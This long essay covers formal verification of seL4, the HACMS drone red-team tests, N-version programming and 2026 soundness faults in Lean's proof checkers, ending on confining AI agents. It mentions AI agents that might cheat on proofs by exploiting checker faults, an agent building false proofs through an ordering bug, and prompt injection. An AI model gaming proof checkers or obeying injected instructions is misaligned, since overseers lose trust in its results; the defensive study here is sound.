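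EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the work took a few weeks. That is a poor guide to what the computing cost, and Lim and colleagues list the cost of generating proofs among the things that still have to improve. But people did not need to review the proofs themselves, and no human team could have written 180 million lines in a practical amount of time.

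For every input below 64 megabytes, the program is guaranteed to end normally, without misusing memory or failing one of its own checks. This guarantee applies to single-threaded programs on RISC-V with a fixed amount of memory. Most people run these libraries on Intel, AMD or Arm processors, which need different binaries from a separate run of the compiler, so they have to trust the compiler again.

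*Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) indicates how much harder verification is on common processors. Leip's team began in mid-September and by the end of October had a machine-checked proof about a complete run of a small x86 program that uses glibc, the standard C library on most Linux systems. Before such a program's own code starts, glibc executes about ten times as many distinct instructions as the simpler library that Anthropic used on RISC-V. One text-comparison routine has 316 instructions in the version glibc selected, against 14 in the simpler library.

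The x86 theorem assumes one processor model and a Linux kernel in which memory requests never fail. It also allows the program to crash during start-up. Zellic and V12 sell security services, so they have an interest in the method's success, but six weeks is a very short time to get this far.

### A proof that misses the second read

Lim and colleagues, who have worked on fuzzing for a decade, accept that the library proofs are valid but object to what they prove. A fuzz harness typically makes one fixed sequence of calls, while real programs use a library in many ways.

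They illustrate this with an invented library that reads data from a buffer in pieces. Each call should copy no more than what is left. By mistake, the code limits each request to the total size of the buffer. Suppose the buffer holds 64 bytes and a program asks for 40 bytes twice:

- The first call copies bytes 0 to 39, which is correct.
- The second call should copy the remaining 24 bytes. The code compares 40 with 64, sees no problem, and copies bytes 40 to 79. The last 16 of those are outside the buffer.

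The harness opens the buffer, reads it once and closes it. A proof that the harness never crashes is correct for every input, but it covers only a single read, and any program that reads twice can trigger the fault.

Lim and colleagues propose "verification harnesses", which can turn their input into any sequence of calls that the library's rules allow. A proof about such a harness would cover every program that follows those rules. They have released harnesses for 29 libraries as challenges, and they expect the proofs to be harder because the library's state persists across call sequences of any length.

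A kernel proof has to deal with this difficulty from the start, and seL4's invariants are there to do that. Anthropic's results are therefore limited evidence of how much work an AI-written kernel proof would take, because they mostly don't cover the part that took the seL4 team longest.

### AI proofs closer to the kernel

OpenNET reports that Anthropic also used Claude to prove that the Linux kernel's implementation of zlib, a compression format, follows the published standard. This is a stronger result than proving that the code doesn't crash. But compression is unusually easy to verify, because a routine takes some data and returns other data without managing page tables or switching between programs.

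*Formal Verification of an Out-of-Order Multiprocessor against an In-Order Weak-Memory ISA* (2026) addresses the layer beneath the kernel. It describes a proof, written mostly by AI agents, that a processor design with any number of cores behaves as its instruction set requires. The agents could change invariants and helper lemmas freely, but needed approval to change the hardware design or the specification. The researchers manually reviewed about 500 lines of generated definitions. Work of this kind could eventually replace seL4's assumption that the hardware works with a theorem about the design, although a factory could still produce a faulty chip.

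The division of labour was similar in *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST* (2026), which covers part of a widely used decompression library. Over 1,595 sessions on one central function, agents built proofs and updated them to reflect human-approved revisions, while people controlled the models and specifications. The work produced 22 theorems about C functions, each of which depends on stated conditions about how other code calls those functions. It also exposed a case of undefined behaviour in the original code.

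None of these is a proof of a whole kernel, but they cover many of the skills that one requires: reasoning about machine code, C, concurrency in hardware, and specifications that people wrote for a purpose other than testing. They give no reason to think that AI agents couldn't verify a kernel of seL4's size.

### Does cheap proof remove the need for a small base?

If effort grows with the square of the specification's size, making proof a hundred times more efficient allows a specification only ten times as large for the same effort. Linux has about 4,000 times as much code as seL4. If its specification were larger in the same proportion, verifying it as a single piece would take 4,000², or 16 million, times as much effort as verifying seL4. Splitting it perfectly into modules of seL4's size would reduce this to 4,000 times, but Linux's parts aren't isolated from one another.

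Proof effort may grow more slowly with code size for AI agents than for people. In that case the specification becomes the bottleneck, since a person still has to judge whether it is right. seL4's early abstract specification had 4,900 lines for 8,500 lines of C. At the same ratio, Linux would need a specification of about 23 million lines. At 100 lines an hour, a careful reader would finish the seL4 specification in 49 hours and the Linux one in about 130 working years.

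AI can write specifications too, but less reliably than it writes proofs. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) collects evidence on this. In one benchmark, models described real systems in a formal language with almost perfect syntax, but the descriptions matched the code only about 46% of the time. In another test, Lean accepted 89.5% of the mathematical statements an agent wrote, but only 60.5% of all the statements meant what they were supposed to.

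In their neatest example, the researchers gave a model the false claim that if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51. The correct value is 5 × 9 = 45. The model's formal version declared x to be a whole number, but no whole number satisfies 3^x = 5. Anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false claim became provable, and a proof checker would have accepted it.

Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells verification, and their conclusion that specifications need expert attention suits its business, but the examples support it. Asking another model to review the specification helps only partly. In one study they cite, AI judges missed a quarter of the failures in AI-written specifications.

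A better answer is to prove short properties of large systems. A statement that one virtual machine can't read another's memory need not get longer as the kernel grows. If agents can prove such a statement about a big kernel, nobody has to read the millions of lines of specification between it and the code. This is the strongest case for relaxing the limit on size. The Signal proofs are a step toward this, since they connect a few security properties to a large amount of machine code.

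Short theorems still depend on long lists of assumptions. *Who watches the watchers*, on kirancodes.me, reports that testing a verified version of zlib with random inputs exposed a buffer overflow in the Lean runtime, the unproved code that every compiled Lean program relies on. A kernel's proof similarly depends on assumptions about hardware. One model of the processor can serve for every program, but each driver needs a model of its own device, and manufacturers often publish little about their devices. seL4 has only one driver, for the timer, and its developers still missed a register and misjudged a cache instruction. A verified Linux would need accurate models of thousands of devices, and even an agent that writes flawless proofs could not tell from the code alone which of those models were false.

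## Does a verified kernel make the system built on it safe?

seL4 enforces whatever distribution of capabilities the system starts with. Other programs create that distribution, run the devices and decide which data may pass between partitions. A fault in any of them can harm users while the kernel does exactly what its specification requires. The best evidence of what a verified kernel adds to a whole system comes from two aircraft that a US military programme rebuilt and then gave to professional hackers to attack.

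### What the kernel leaves to other programs

One of the aircraft was a quadcopter with two computers. The flight computer controlled the motors, while the mission computer talked to the ground station and ran the camera. Klein, Andronick and colleagues, in *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, explain the design with a simplified mission computer, which has four main components on top of seL4:

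- The radio driver exchanges encrypted messages with the ground station.
- The crypto component holds the keys, checks and decrypts each command, and forwards only the genuine ones.
- The CAN driver sends those commands over the aircraft's internal network, a CAN bus, to the flight computer.
- A Linux virtual machine runs the camera and the Wi-Fi. The designers assume that an attacker may control it.

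The main requirement is that only genuine commands from the ground station reach the flight computer. The kernel ensures that messages travel only along permitted channels, but it cannot check whether a command is genuine. If a fault in the crypto component lets a forged command through, the kernel delivers it.

A malicious radio driver can drop messages, but it can't forge them without the keys. The CAN driver is more dangerous because it handles commands after the crypto component has checked them, so an attacker who took it over could send the flight computer anything. Klein and colleagues nevertheless describe the crypto component as the only trusted one. Drivers for devices with direct memory access also need an IOMMU or a proof of their own.

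The system's safety also depends on the first program the kernel starts, because that program hands out the capabilities. According to Klein and colleagues, a system of this size has tens of thousands of kernel objects and capabilities, too many to check by hand.

*Formal System Verification for Trustworthy Embedded Systems* (Andronick, Klein and Murray, 2012) sets out what a proof about a whole system would require. The kernel must isolate the untrusted components, which seL4's theorems cover. The code of each trusted component must match a description of what it does. There must also be a proof that the model of how the components take turns matches the real system. For the aircraft, Klein and colleagues concede that the last link between the proofs and the security of the whole system was still an informal argument.

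### One wrong capability

In the quadcopter, only the crypto component should hold a capability to send messages to the CAN driver. Suppose a developer writes the set-up code by hand and copies the wrong line, so that the camera partition gets this capability too. The attack then goes as follows:

1. At start-up, the first program puts the capability in slot 7 of the camera partition's table. The kernel allows this because the first program has the authority to do it.
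2. An attacker breaks into the camera partition over Wi-Fi and sends a command to change course, using the capability in slot 7.
3. The kernel looks in slot 7, finds the right to send, and delivers the message to the CAN driver.
4. The CAN driver passes the command to the flight computer, and the aircraft turns.

The kernel followed its specification. But the camera partition started with more authority than the developer's intended policy allows, so the integrity theorem doesn't apply to that policy. It applies to a policy with an extra edge from the camera to the CAN driver, and seL4 enforces that policy. The camera partition still can't read the crypto component's keys. Authority confinement prevents the camera partition from gaining authority beyond what this second policy allows, but the kernel won't remove the extra authority the partition started with.

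A worse mistake would be to give the camera partition a capability for the page that holds the keys, because the attacker could then read them and forge commands by radio.

The aircraft's developers reduced this risk by generating the set-up automatically. In the CAmkES framework, a developer describes the components and the connections between them. A tool turns this description into a complete list of objects and capabilities, and generates a proof that the list creates the same connections. A stray capability from the camera to the CAN driver would add a connection, so the proof would fail. But if the developer mistakenly put that connection in the description, the proof would succeed, because it only shows that the connections match the description.

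### How far capabilities prevent confused deputies

A wrong grant gives an attacker authority directly, whereas in a confused deputy attack the attacker misuses the authority of a more privileged program. Capabilities stop the attack on the print server described earlier, and Heiser concludes that seL4 is not prone to confused deputy attacks in general.

Using seL4 does not rule out confused deputies in the systems built on it. A file server on seL4 can still accept a file name as text and open the file with its own authority, even if the client has no right to that file. The kernel checks only whether the client may send the server a message. To avoid the problem, the server's programmer has to use capabilities for individual files too.

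A deputy can also be misled by false data. On Boeing's helicopter, the mission manager navigated using information from the camera. Klein and colleagues write that attackers who took over the camera's virtual machine could, at worst, send the mission manager incorrect data, so the mission manager had to check what it received. It needs authority over the aircraft's course to do its job, and no distribution of capabilities can ensure that it uses this authority correctly.

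### How HACMS rebuilt two aircraft

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran the High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS) in three 18-month phases, ending in 2017. Computerworld's *Secure UAVs step closer following NICTA tests* puts the cost of the aircraft project at US$18 million. Researchers developed their methods on a quadcopter they named the SMACCMCopter, and Boeing's engineers applied them to the Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter about 10 metres long that can fly with or without a pilot.

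Before the rebuild, a red team of professional penetration testers attacked both aircraft. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) reports that the team connected to the quadcopter in flight, commanded it to ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and took control. *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* (Cofer, Gacek and colleagues) reports that the team compromised the helicopter within an hour by exploiting configuration and memory faults in other suppliers' components. The team could have crashed the helicopter or sent it anywhere.

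The helicopter's original mission software had 87,000 lines of C++ and ran on Linux. Klein and colleagues describe the rebuild in four steps, slightly simplified:

1. Put all the mission software, including Linux, in one virtual machine on seL4. This adds no security by itself, since an attacker who gets in still controls everything.
2. Split the software into several virtual machines connected by narrow channels, and give shared resources such as the network their own components.
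3. Rewrite the critical parts as small programs that run directly on seL4. These were communications, cryptography and the mission manager. The camera and Wi-Fi stayed in a Linux virtual machine.
4. Work out what an attacker would gain by taking over each component.

The team wrote the new programs in Ivory, a language that rules out memory errors such as buffer overflows. Ivory doesn't guarantee that a program does what it was designed to do, so most of the rewritten code had a weaker guarantee than the kernel. The helicopter's flight computer kept an unverified commercial operating system, VxWorks. Cofer and colleagues considered this acceptable because outsiders could reach the flight computer only through the mission computer.

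### What the red team could do

The programme assumed attackers who knew everything about the aircraft but had no physical access to them. The red team had the source code and the documents. Fisher reports in *DARPA's HACMS Program* that its members also attended design meetings. The tests became harder as the programme went on.

| Stage | Access | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Before the rebuild | Six weeks, with source code and documents | Took control of both aircraft |
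| After phase 1, quadcopter | Six weeks, remote attacks only | No break-in |
| After phase 2, both aircraft | Six weeks, plus administrator ("root") access to the camera's Linux partition | No remote break-in and no escape from the partition |
| Phase 3, helicopter in flight | Infected USB device and malicious camera software | Both attacks failed |

In one phase 2 test, the red team attacked the quadcopter from inside its camera partition during a flight. The team destroyed the camera application, but the quadcopter kept flying. In February 2017, the helicopter flew with a safety pilot on board while malicious software tried to change its course.

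The phase 1 result is little evidence about seL4, because the quadcopter had only one processor then and didn't yet run the kernel. The quadcopter's developers had written about 80,000 lines of new code and proved that it would drop any message that was malformed or lacked the right credentials. Evidently that was enough to stop the red team's remote attacks. The quadcopter began running seL4 in phase 2, and the root access tested the isolation that a separation kernel is meant to provide. But none of the tests ran the same software on an unverified microkernel, so they don't show how much protection the proof added to that of partitioning alone.

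DARPA's own case study, *HACMS*, goes further and describes the hackers in the helicopter's camera partition as "mathematically guaranteed" to stay there. I doubt that the proofs of the time supported that claim. The helicopter's original mission computer had an x86 processor, and Klein and colleagues list current proofs only for 32-bit Arm. If the rebuilt version stayed on x86, its kernel had no correctness proof. The quadcopter's mission computer did use a 32-bit Arm processor, but it ran Linux in a virtual machine, and seL4's integrity and confidentiality theorems still don't cover 32-bit Arm in hypervisor mode.

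Some attacks were also out of scope. The designers couldn't prevent jamming, and they assumed that any command from an authorised user was legitimate, even one to crash the aircraft. An attacker who stole an operator's credentials could therefore fly it. *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (2025) describes a related threat to aircraft built this way, in which a well-formed command can still do harm.

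The red team was more careful in its final report than DARPA was in its summary. Cofer and colleagues quote the team as finding the aircraft resilient against "most forms of attack", with no memory corruption or breach of isolation in the verified components it assessed. This is a very good result, because the same people had easily hijacked both aircraft a few years earlier.

### How much does a failed attack prove?

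In August 2021, DARPA invited the public to try to hack the SMACCMCopter drone at DEF CON, a hacking convention in Las Vegas. According to the event's programme, Aerospace Village's *DEFCON 29*, Collins Aerospace brought a working SMACCMCopter that could not fly. Participants got Wi-Fi access to a virtual machine on the drone's mission computer and had to break out of it to read or change the keys that protected the radio link. DARPA's programme manager told Air Force Magazine that nobody succeeded, and the magazine's article, *DARPA Drone Cybersecurity Software Foils Hackers in Demo*, called the software "unhackable". Gernot Heiser (2021) wrote on the seL4 mailing list that seL4 had "defeated the hackers comprehensively".

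A failed attack is evidence of security only to the extent that the attackers would have found a flaw if there was one. Suppose that before the test we think there is a 50% chance of an exploitable flaw:

- If the attackers would find such a flaw 80% of the time, their failure lowers the chance to 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.5), or about 17%.
- If they would find it 5% of the time, their failure lowers the chance to 0.475 ÷ (0.475 + 0.5), or about 49%.

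The numbers are invented, but the HACMS tests are probably closer to the first case and DEF CON to the second. The red team had six weeks and knew the system well. The stand at DEF CON was open for at most 12 hours over two days, and neither account gives the number of people who tried or their experience with seL4. Anyone with an exploit for a kernel like this would also gain far more by keeping it secret than by showing it at a conference.

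The drone's kernel probably had faults that nobody noticed. A likely one is that seL4 didn't save a timer register in hypervisor mode on 32-bit Arm. The drone needed that mode to run its Linux guest. The fault may well have been useless for stealing keys, but years of testing didn't find it.

### Why adoption was slow

Even after HACMS, few manufacturers rushed to adopt seL4, which Heiser calls "the assembly language of OSes". The kernel has no file system or networking and almost no device drivers, so a company that adopts it has to find or write all of these.

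The bigger obstacle was knowing how to assemble the pieces. Heiser writes that designing a good system on seL4 took deep expertise, which was rare because it took so long to acquire. Most successful projects either worked closely with seL4's creators or hired several graduates of their university, UNSW Sydney. The Boeing engineers who rebuilt the helicopter weren't specialists in formal methods, but they had the kernel's developers as partners.

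According to Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 Microkit*, many developers also used seL4's mechanisms badly and ended up with inefficient designs. CAmkES helped with capabilities, but it was slow and hard to extend.

### Microkit and LionsOS

The Microkit, a newer framework from the same research group, leaves developers fewer choices. seL4's *Microkit User Manual (v2.3.0)* describes it as a tool for systems with a static architecture, in which the designer assigns all resources before the system starts. Programs run in "protection domains", each with an address space, a set of capabilities, a thread and a share of processor time. The developer lists the domains, their memory and the channels between them in a file, and the Microkit creates the capabilities. An engineer who had never built a seL4 system used an early version for a device that protects power stations from cyberattacks.

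This makes the error in the quadcopter example less likely, since the camera gets no capability for the CAN driver unless the file lists a channel between them. In *Verifying the seL4 Microkit*, Weibel, Kocsis and colleagues used automatic tools to prove that the library inside each protection domain meets its specification, and to verify the translation of the developer's file into seL4 access rights. The manual puts security analysis of a complete system outside the Microkit's initial scope, so the developer still has to judge whether the listed channels are safe. The framework itself has also had faults, and the seL4 Foundation announced security fixes in Microkit 2.4.0, released alongside seL4 17.0.0 in late 2026.

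LionsOS, also from UNSW, adds the missing services on top of the Microkit. Each driver, file system or network component is a separate program, and the designer picks the ones the product needs. Embedded systems rarely change how they divide memory or bandwidth, so LionsOS hard-codes each allocation policy in a small module that developers can easily replace.

The drivers are much smaller than their Linux equivalents. Heiser's example is an Ethernet driver written by a second-year student, which has 569 lines, compared with 4,775 in the Linux driver for the same hardware. At 1 to 3 faults per 1,000 lines, the student's driver would have one or two faults and the Linux driver 5 to 14. For devices without a new driver, LionsOS can run an unmodified Linux driver in its own virtual machine. Heiser advises against this for safety-critical devices because they would then depend on all of that Linux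 code.

When several programs share a network card, a LionsOS component called a virtualiser separates their traffic. If it delivers one program's packets to another, the kernel doesn't block the delivery, because each operation involved is permitted. The virtualiser is therefore part of the trusted base for those programs' data. Heiser expects the verification of LionsOS to finish in 2027. Until then, a product built on it has a proved kernel and a partly proved framework, with unproved services on top.

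### seL4 in cars and other products

The largest civilian deployment Heiser describes is in electric cars from the Chinese manufacturer NIO. It began in 2024 with the ONVO L60, which runs SkyOS, NIO's own system based on seL4. NIO has since extended the deployment to updated versions of other models. Heiser also lists an aircraft-to-ground voice system and unnamed national security systems. DARPA reports applying the HACMS tools to satellites and self-driving convoy trucks. Collins Aerospace (2025) has completed a first integration of seL4 with its mission software for autonomous aircraft.

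These products show that companies can build on seL4 at scale, but not how much of the proof applies to the kernels in them. Heiser doesn't say how the kernel in NIO's cars is configured. The seL4 Foundation considers the real-time version indispensable for uses such as cars, and that version had no complete correctness proof until June 2026. If the first L60s used that version, or ran one kernel across several processor cores, their kernel's design came from seL4 but the theorems didn't apply to it when the cars went on sale.

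## Is one verified base better than several independent ones?

A car or aircraft built on seL4 relies on a single kernel to isolate its programs, so one exploitable fault in that kernel can expose all of them. The alternative is to use two or more mechanisms, so that an attacker has to defeat every one. Whether this is safer depends mostly on how often the mechanisms fail together. Researchers measured this for ordinary programs in the 1980s. More recent evidence comes from proof checkers, which are themselves small trusted bases and had problems in the summer of 2026.

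### The case for one base and the case for several

With a single base, all the scrutiny goes to one system. seL4's original proof took 11 person-years, and a team that split that effort between two kernels would probably finish neither proof. A second component also adds its own faults and gives an attacker more code to work on. In OpenAI's search for Linux flaws, the emulator meant to contain the experiment turned out to be exploitable.

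Adding a base can even make a system less secure. If two servers with different kernels each hold a copy of the same key, an attacker only has to break into the weaker one to steal it. On a single machine the effect is mixed. If seL4 runs in a virtual machine on top of a hypervisor, a program that takes over seL4 still has to defeat the hypervisor to reach the neighbouring virtual machines, which makes them safer. But the hypervisor can read all of seL4's memory, so the programs on seL4 now depend on both seL4 and the hypervisor.

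The argument for several bases is that nobody can be sure any one of them is safe. Until July 2026, a program with the right capabilities could crash the best-verified version of seL4, because the proof didn't model when a cache instruction was safe. A backup computer with a different kernel might well have kept running.

### What shared failures cost

Suppose two layers each have a 0.01 probability of failing during the life of a system:

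- If an attacker must defeat both and they fail independently, the probability is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001.
- If a tenth of each layer's failures have a cause that defeats both layers, that cause alone contributes 0.001. Each layer has 0.009 left for failures of its own, so the total is 0.001 + 0.009 × 0.009, or about 0.0011.
- If defeating either layer is enough, the probability is 1 − 0.99 × 0.99, or about 0.02.

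Sharing a tenth of the failures therefore makes the pair eleven times as likely to fail as it would be if the layers were independent, though still about nine times less likely to fail than one layer. Adding a third layer with the same shared cause only lowers the probability of failure from 0.00108 to 0.00100, whereas cutting the pair's shared fraction from 10% to 5% lowers it to about 0.0006.

By the same calculation, one base would be as good as two if the money for a second could instead make the first nine times less likely to fail.

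### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

Engineers have run several versions of a program side by side since the late 1970s, a method known as N-version programming. Separate teams write the versions from one specification, and a voter selects the majority's answer. A more cautious variant stops when the versions disagree. Swedish State Railways, for example, used two programs for signal control and switched the lights to red if their results differed.

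The method assumes that programmers who work separately make different mistakes. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs that determine from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran the programs on a million more inputs and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference program.

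The programs were very good. Six never failed, and the worst failed on about 1% of the inputs. If their failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 126 of the million inputs, given their individual failure rates. The actual number was 1,255, about ten times as many. Eight programs failed at once on two of the inputs.

Some parts of the problem were harder than others. To decide whether three points lie on a straight line, a program can check whether the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees, since it could be either depending on which point is in the middle. More than one programmer forgot one of the two cases. As a result, one of their programs failed on 231 inputs and another failed on 37, all of which were among the 231.

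But programs that share a mistake don't always fail on the same inputs. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which goes wrong when the computer rounds the numbers. The mistake caused between 71 and 206 failures in each program, but only eight inputs made more than one program fail this way.

### The replies

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, the method's leading proponent, and several of his former students rejected the result. They said the students in the experiment had followed a "casual programming process", with too little testing and too small a problem. In their own study of six programs, they had found only one identical pair among the 82 faults they removed before acceptance.

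*A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* answered that shared failures should be measured rather than identical faults, because a voter compares outputs. *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) examined the faults in the 27 programs and explained how different faults can make programs fail on the same input. The UCLA specification also ran to 64 pages and prescribed many of the algorithms, which left the programmers less room to differ. Most importantly, a NASA-led group that included John Kelly, one of the critics, repeated the test on 20 other programs in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* and also rejected the hypothesis that programs fail independently.

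The reply also lists failure rates, which favour the method more than the surrounding argument does. Kelly's row comes from an earlier experiment at UCLA, whose inputs may have been deliberately hard.

| Experiment | Average single program | Three programs voting | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight and Leveson, 27 programs | 0.0007 | 0.00004 | about 18 times |
| NASA, 20 programs | 0.006 | 0.0002 | about 30 times |
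| Kelly, 18 programs | 0.27 | 0.20 | about 1.4 times |

In Knight and Leveson's experiment, a single program was wrong on about 700 inputs in a million. Voting among three programs reduced that to about 40, which made it well worth having. If the programs had failed independently, the figure would have been about one, so an engineer who trusted the independence formula would have underestimated the failure rate by a factor of about 40. Knight and Leveson wrote that their result did not mean the method should never be used.

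Designers of passenger aircraft aim for less than one critical failure in a billion hours, which is about 114,000 years and too long to test. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, concluded that experiments cannot justify assuming that separately written versions of a program fail independently at that level of reliability.

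Even a measured failure rate can be misleading for security, because attackers choose their inputs. Suppose two programs have unrelated faults, each triggered by one input in a million. A random input would trigger both about once in a trillion tries, but an attacker who knows both faults may be able to build one input that triggers both. In July 2026, somebody did this to two proof checkers.

### How a small checker limits what people must trust

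A proof assistant contains hundreds of thousands of lines of code that search for proofs, but only its checker has to be correct. A soundness fault lets the checker accept a contradiction, from which every statement can be proved.

Isabelle, which checks the seL4 proofs, uses a design that Robin Milner invented half a century ago. Isabelle has a protected data type called "theorem", and only a small set of functions can create values of that type. Each function applies one rule of logic. For example, one takes the theorems "A implies B" and "A" and returns the theorem "B". Search tools, users and AI agents can call these functions in any order, but they have no other way to make a theorem.

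Lean's search tools instead produce a complete proof as data, which the checker goes through afterwards. This uses far more memory, but it lets anyone write another checker and run it on the same data. Lean's developers recommended doing so for important proofs, and a Lean presentation in June 2026 argued that disagreement between checkers exposes faults that none would catch alone.

Paulson, who created Isabelle, argues for one smaller checker in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026). He points out that Lean's checker has built-in rules for defining data types. Isabelle derives such definitions from a few basic axioms, outside the trusted code, so a mistake in deriving them can't produce a contradiction. He compares relying on a second checker to towing a spare car that also fails to start. He knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught a soundness fault that a proof assistant's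 own checker had missed. He concedes that Isabelle has had soundness faults too.

### The faults in Lean's checker

On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about sequences of whole numbers. Lean and nanoda, an independent checker written in Rust, both accepted the disproof, but it was bogus. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction, and the developers had a fix within an hour.

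*Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, by Lean's creator Leonardo de Moura (2026), explains what went wrong. When a user defines certain complicated data types, Lean's checker builds an auxiliary type. This step dropped some arguments before the checker had examined them, so an attacker could hide nonsense in them and derive any theorem. nanoda did examine those arguments, but the version Kumar used failed to check a type name elsewhere, and his proof hid the nonsense in a form that this version accepted. The nanoda developers had fixed their fault a week earlier, so a current copy would have rejected the proof.

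A third checker, lean4lean, had exactly the same fault as the official checker because its author had ported that part of the official checker's code. Its developers were proving lean4lean correct at the time, but hadn't reached the part with the fault.

More faults followed in August, and de Moura published a second postmortem on the 24th. Lean's release notes for version 4.33.1 (2026) describe several of them. In one, the checker stored the equalities it had found. After finding a = b and b = c, it accepted a = c without testing it, even though the test might have failed. The result then depended on the order of earlier checks, and an OpenAI agent used this to construct two different proofs of a contradiction.

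Another fault was that Lean's checker skipped its ban on extracting data from proofs when it couldn't work out whether an expression was a statement. Lean needs this ban because it treats any two proofs of the same statement as equal. Without it, a user could put 0 in one proof and 1 in another and conclude that 0 = 1.

| Fault in Lean's official checker | Did nanoda reject the false proof? |
|---|---|
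| Unexamined argument in a data type (July) | Only in its latest version |
| Data extracted from a proof | No |
| Equality answers that depended on order | Yes |
| Memory corruption when a 32-bit counter overflowed | Yes, it was unaffected |
| Mistakes behind six further fixes | Yes |

AI systems found most of these faults. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI reported several that the company's internal models had discovered. Paulson's objection was out of date within weeks, because nanoda did reject false proofs that the official checker accepted. However, nanoda would have missed one of the faults, and people and AI agents found the faults by attacking the official checker, not through a warning from nanoda.

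Neither de Moura's first postmortem nor the release notes name a genuine theorem that depended on any of these faults. An author was unlikely to trigger the July fault by accident, because Lean's ordinary input tools reject the malformed definition. An attacker had to bypass those tools and send the definition straight to the checker. The worry was that an AI agent told to prove something might cheat this way. Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer, wrote in December that he had not yet seen an agent try this unless asked to.

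Users also rely on more than the checker. In September, Trail of Bits' *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) described a fault in a Lean function that splits text strings. The fault made Lean display a nonsensical proof of Fermat's Last Theorem as correct, although the checker had no fault.

### Five checkers, some of them proved

Breitner (2026) writes in *Riemann con leche* that running several checkers had worked well for years, until AI models became good at finding faults in them. By December the community had 36 checkers. He still thought the real solution was a checker proved never to accept a false statement.

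Lean 4.35.0 includes four checkers besides the official one, among them nanoda, lean4lean and con-leche (de Moura, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, 15 October 2026). Anthropic's Claude models wrote con-leche under Breitner's close supervision. Claude also proved it consistent, which means that everything con-leche accepts can be interpreted as true statements about sets. A contradiction can't be interpreted this way, so con-leche can't accept one.

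The official checker verified the proof about con-leche. This apparent circularity could let a false theorem through con-leche only if con-leche had a fault and the proof that it has none exploited a fault in the official checker. Anyone worried about that can also run the proof through nanoda.

The proof covers con-leche's source code but not the Lean compiler and runtime, and one of the August faults was in that runtime. Breitner therefore had AI translate con-leche into Rust, which has a different compiler and runtime. A tool called Aeneas then helped to prove that the translation, con-ron, refines the original. The two programs share an algorithm, so they would share any mistake in it, and the proofs are meant to exclude such mistakes. The use of different compilers and runtimes protects against faults in either set. Knight and Leveson recommended something similar in 1986, when they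 urged software designers to study common causes of failure and design against them instead of hoping for diversity by chance.

A user can run all five checkers with one command. If they disagree, the user has reason to reject the proof until somebody explains why. Under that rule, a bad extra checker can only reject good proofs, provided it can't interfere with the others. Isolation matters because a Lean bug, fixed on 22 July 2026, let a malicious program corrupt the checker when both ran in the same process. The new command runs the checks in a sandbox.

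Several checkers are clearly better than one, because there is so little to lose by adding them. con-leche can check Mathlib, Lean's mathematics library of 2.5 million lines, in about 100 seconds, and Breitner first attempted a self-justifying checker only eleven weeks before the October release. De Moura warns, however, that external checkers can't yet handle the very largest developments, some of which exceed 50 million lines. A second operating-system kernel is much harder to justify, because it may take years to verify and the designer has to find a way for it to protect the first kernel's programs at all.

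Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that language models have also made extra versions of ordinary programs cheap to produce, and that people have started experimenting with them. Nothing in Knight and Leveson's results suggests that versions from one model would fail independently. Their programmers worked separately, some 3,000 miles apart, and still made mistakes on the same geometry.

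### Errors that every checker accepts

All five checkers implement the same logic, so if that logic contained a contradiction, even correct checkers would accept proofs of false statements. Such a contradiction is unlikely. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Bresolin and Mamino, 2026) recalls the known result that Lean's logic is consistent if and only if standard set theory is consistent together with the extra assumption that infinitely many "inaccessible" sizes of infinity exist. Many mathematicians accept that assumption.

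A wrong theorem statement is a much more common problem. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false. In this version, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers when n is at least 3, but Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. A sound checker would reject any proof of it. A statement that is true but weaker than intended is more dangerous, because its proof will pass every checker.

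In OpenAI's October release of mathematics papers, about 38 of the 290 results that came with Lean code had code that didn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's conjecture, an open problem in algebra since 1960, but its Lean file proves only a corollary from the same paper. OpenAI never claimed that the file proved the conjecture, but a reader who sees "checked in Lean" could easily assume it did, and running four more checkers on the file would not correct that impression.

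Checking the statement can itself be a big job. Axiom Math's computer-checked classification of the finite simple groups, the building blocks of finite symmetry, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. According to a post about the classification, its writer had not, as of November, met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the "sporadic" groups.

Kernels built to a common standard share any weakness the standard requires. If an aircraft system required both VxWorks 653 and XtratuM to approve every message, XtratuM's check of who owns a port would make up for the missing check in VxWorks 653. But the system would still leak secrets through full queues, because ARINC 653, the standard both kernels follow, requires them to report when a queue is full.

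## Can a small verified kernel confine AI agents?

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop to reach a goal. Nobody can write a complete specification of how the model should behave, so it cannot be proved correct. Several designs therefore leave the model outside the trusted base and put a small conventional program between it and its tools. These designs do not rely on the model to behave well, just as seL4 does not rely on the programs it runs to behave well.

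They worry most about prompt injection, where the agent reads a web page or document that contains instructions and the model follows them as if they came from the user.

### The model proposes and a program decides

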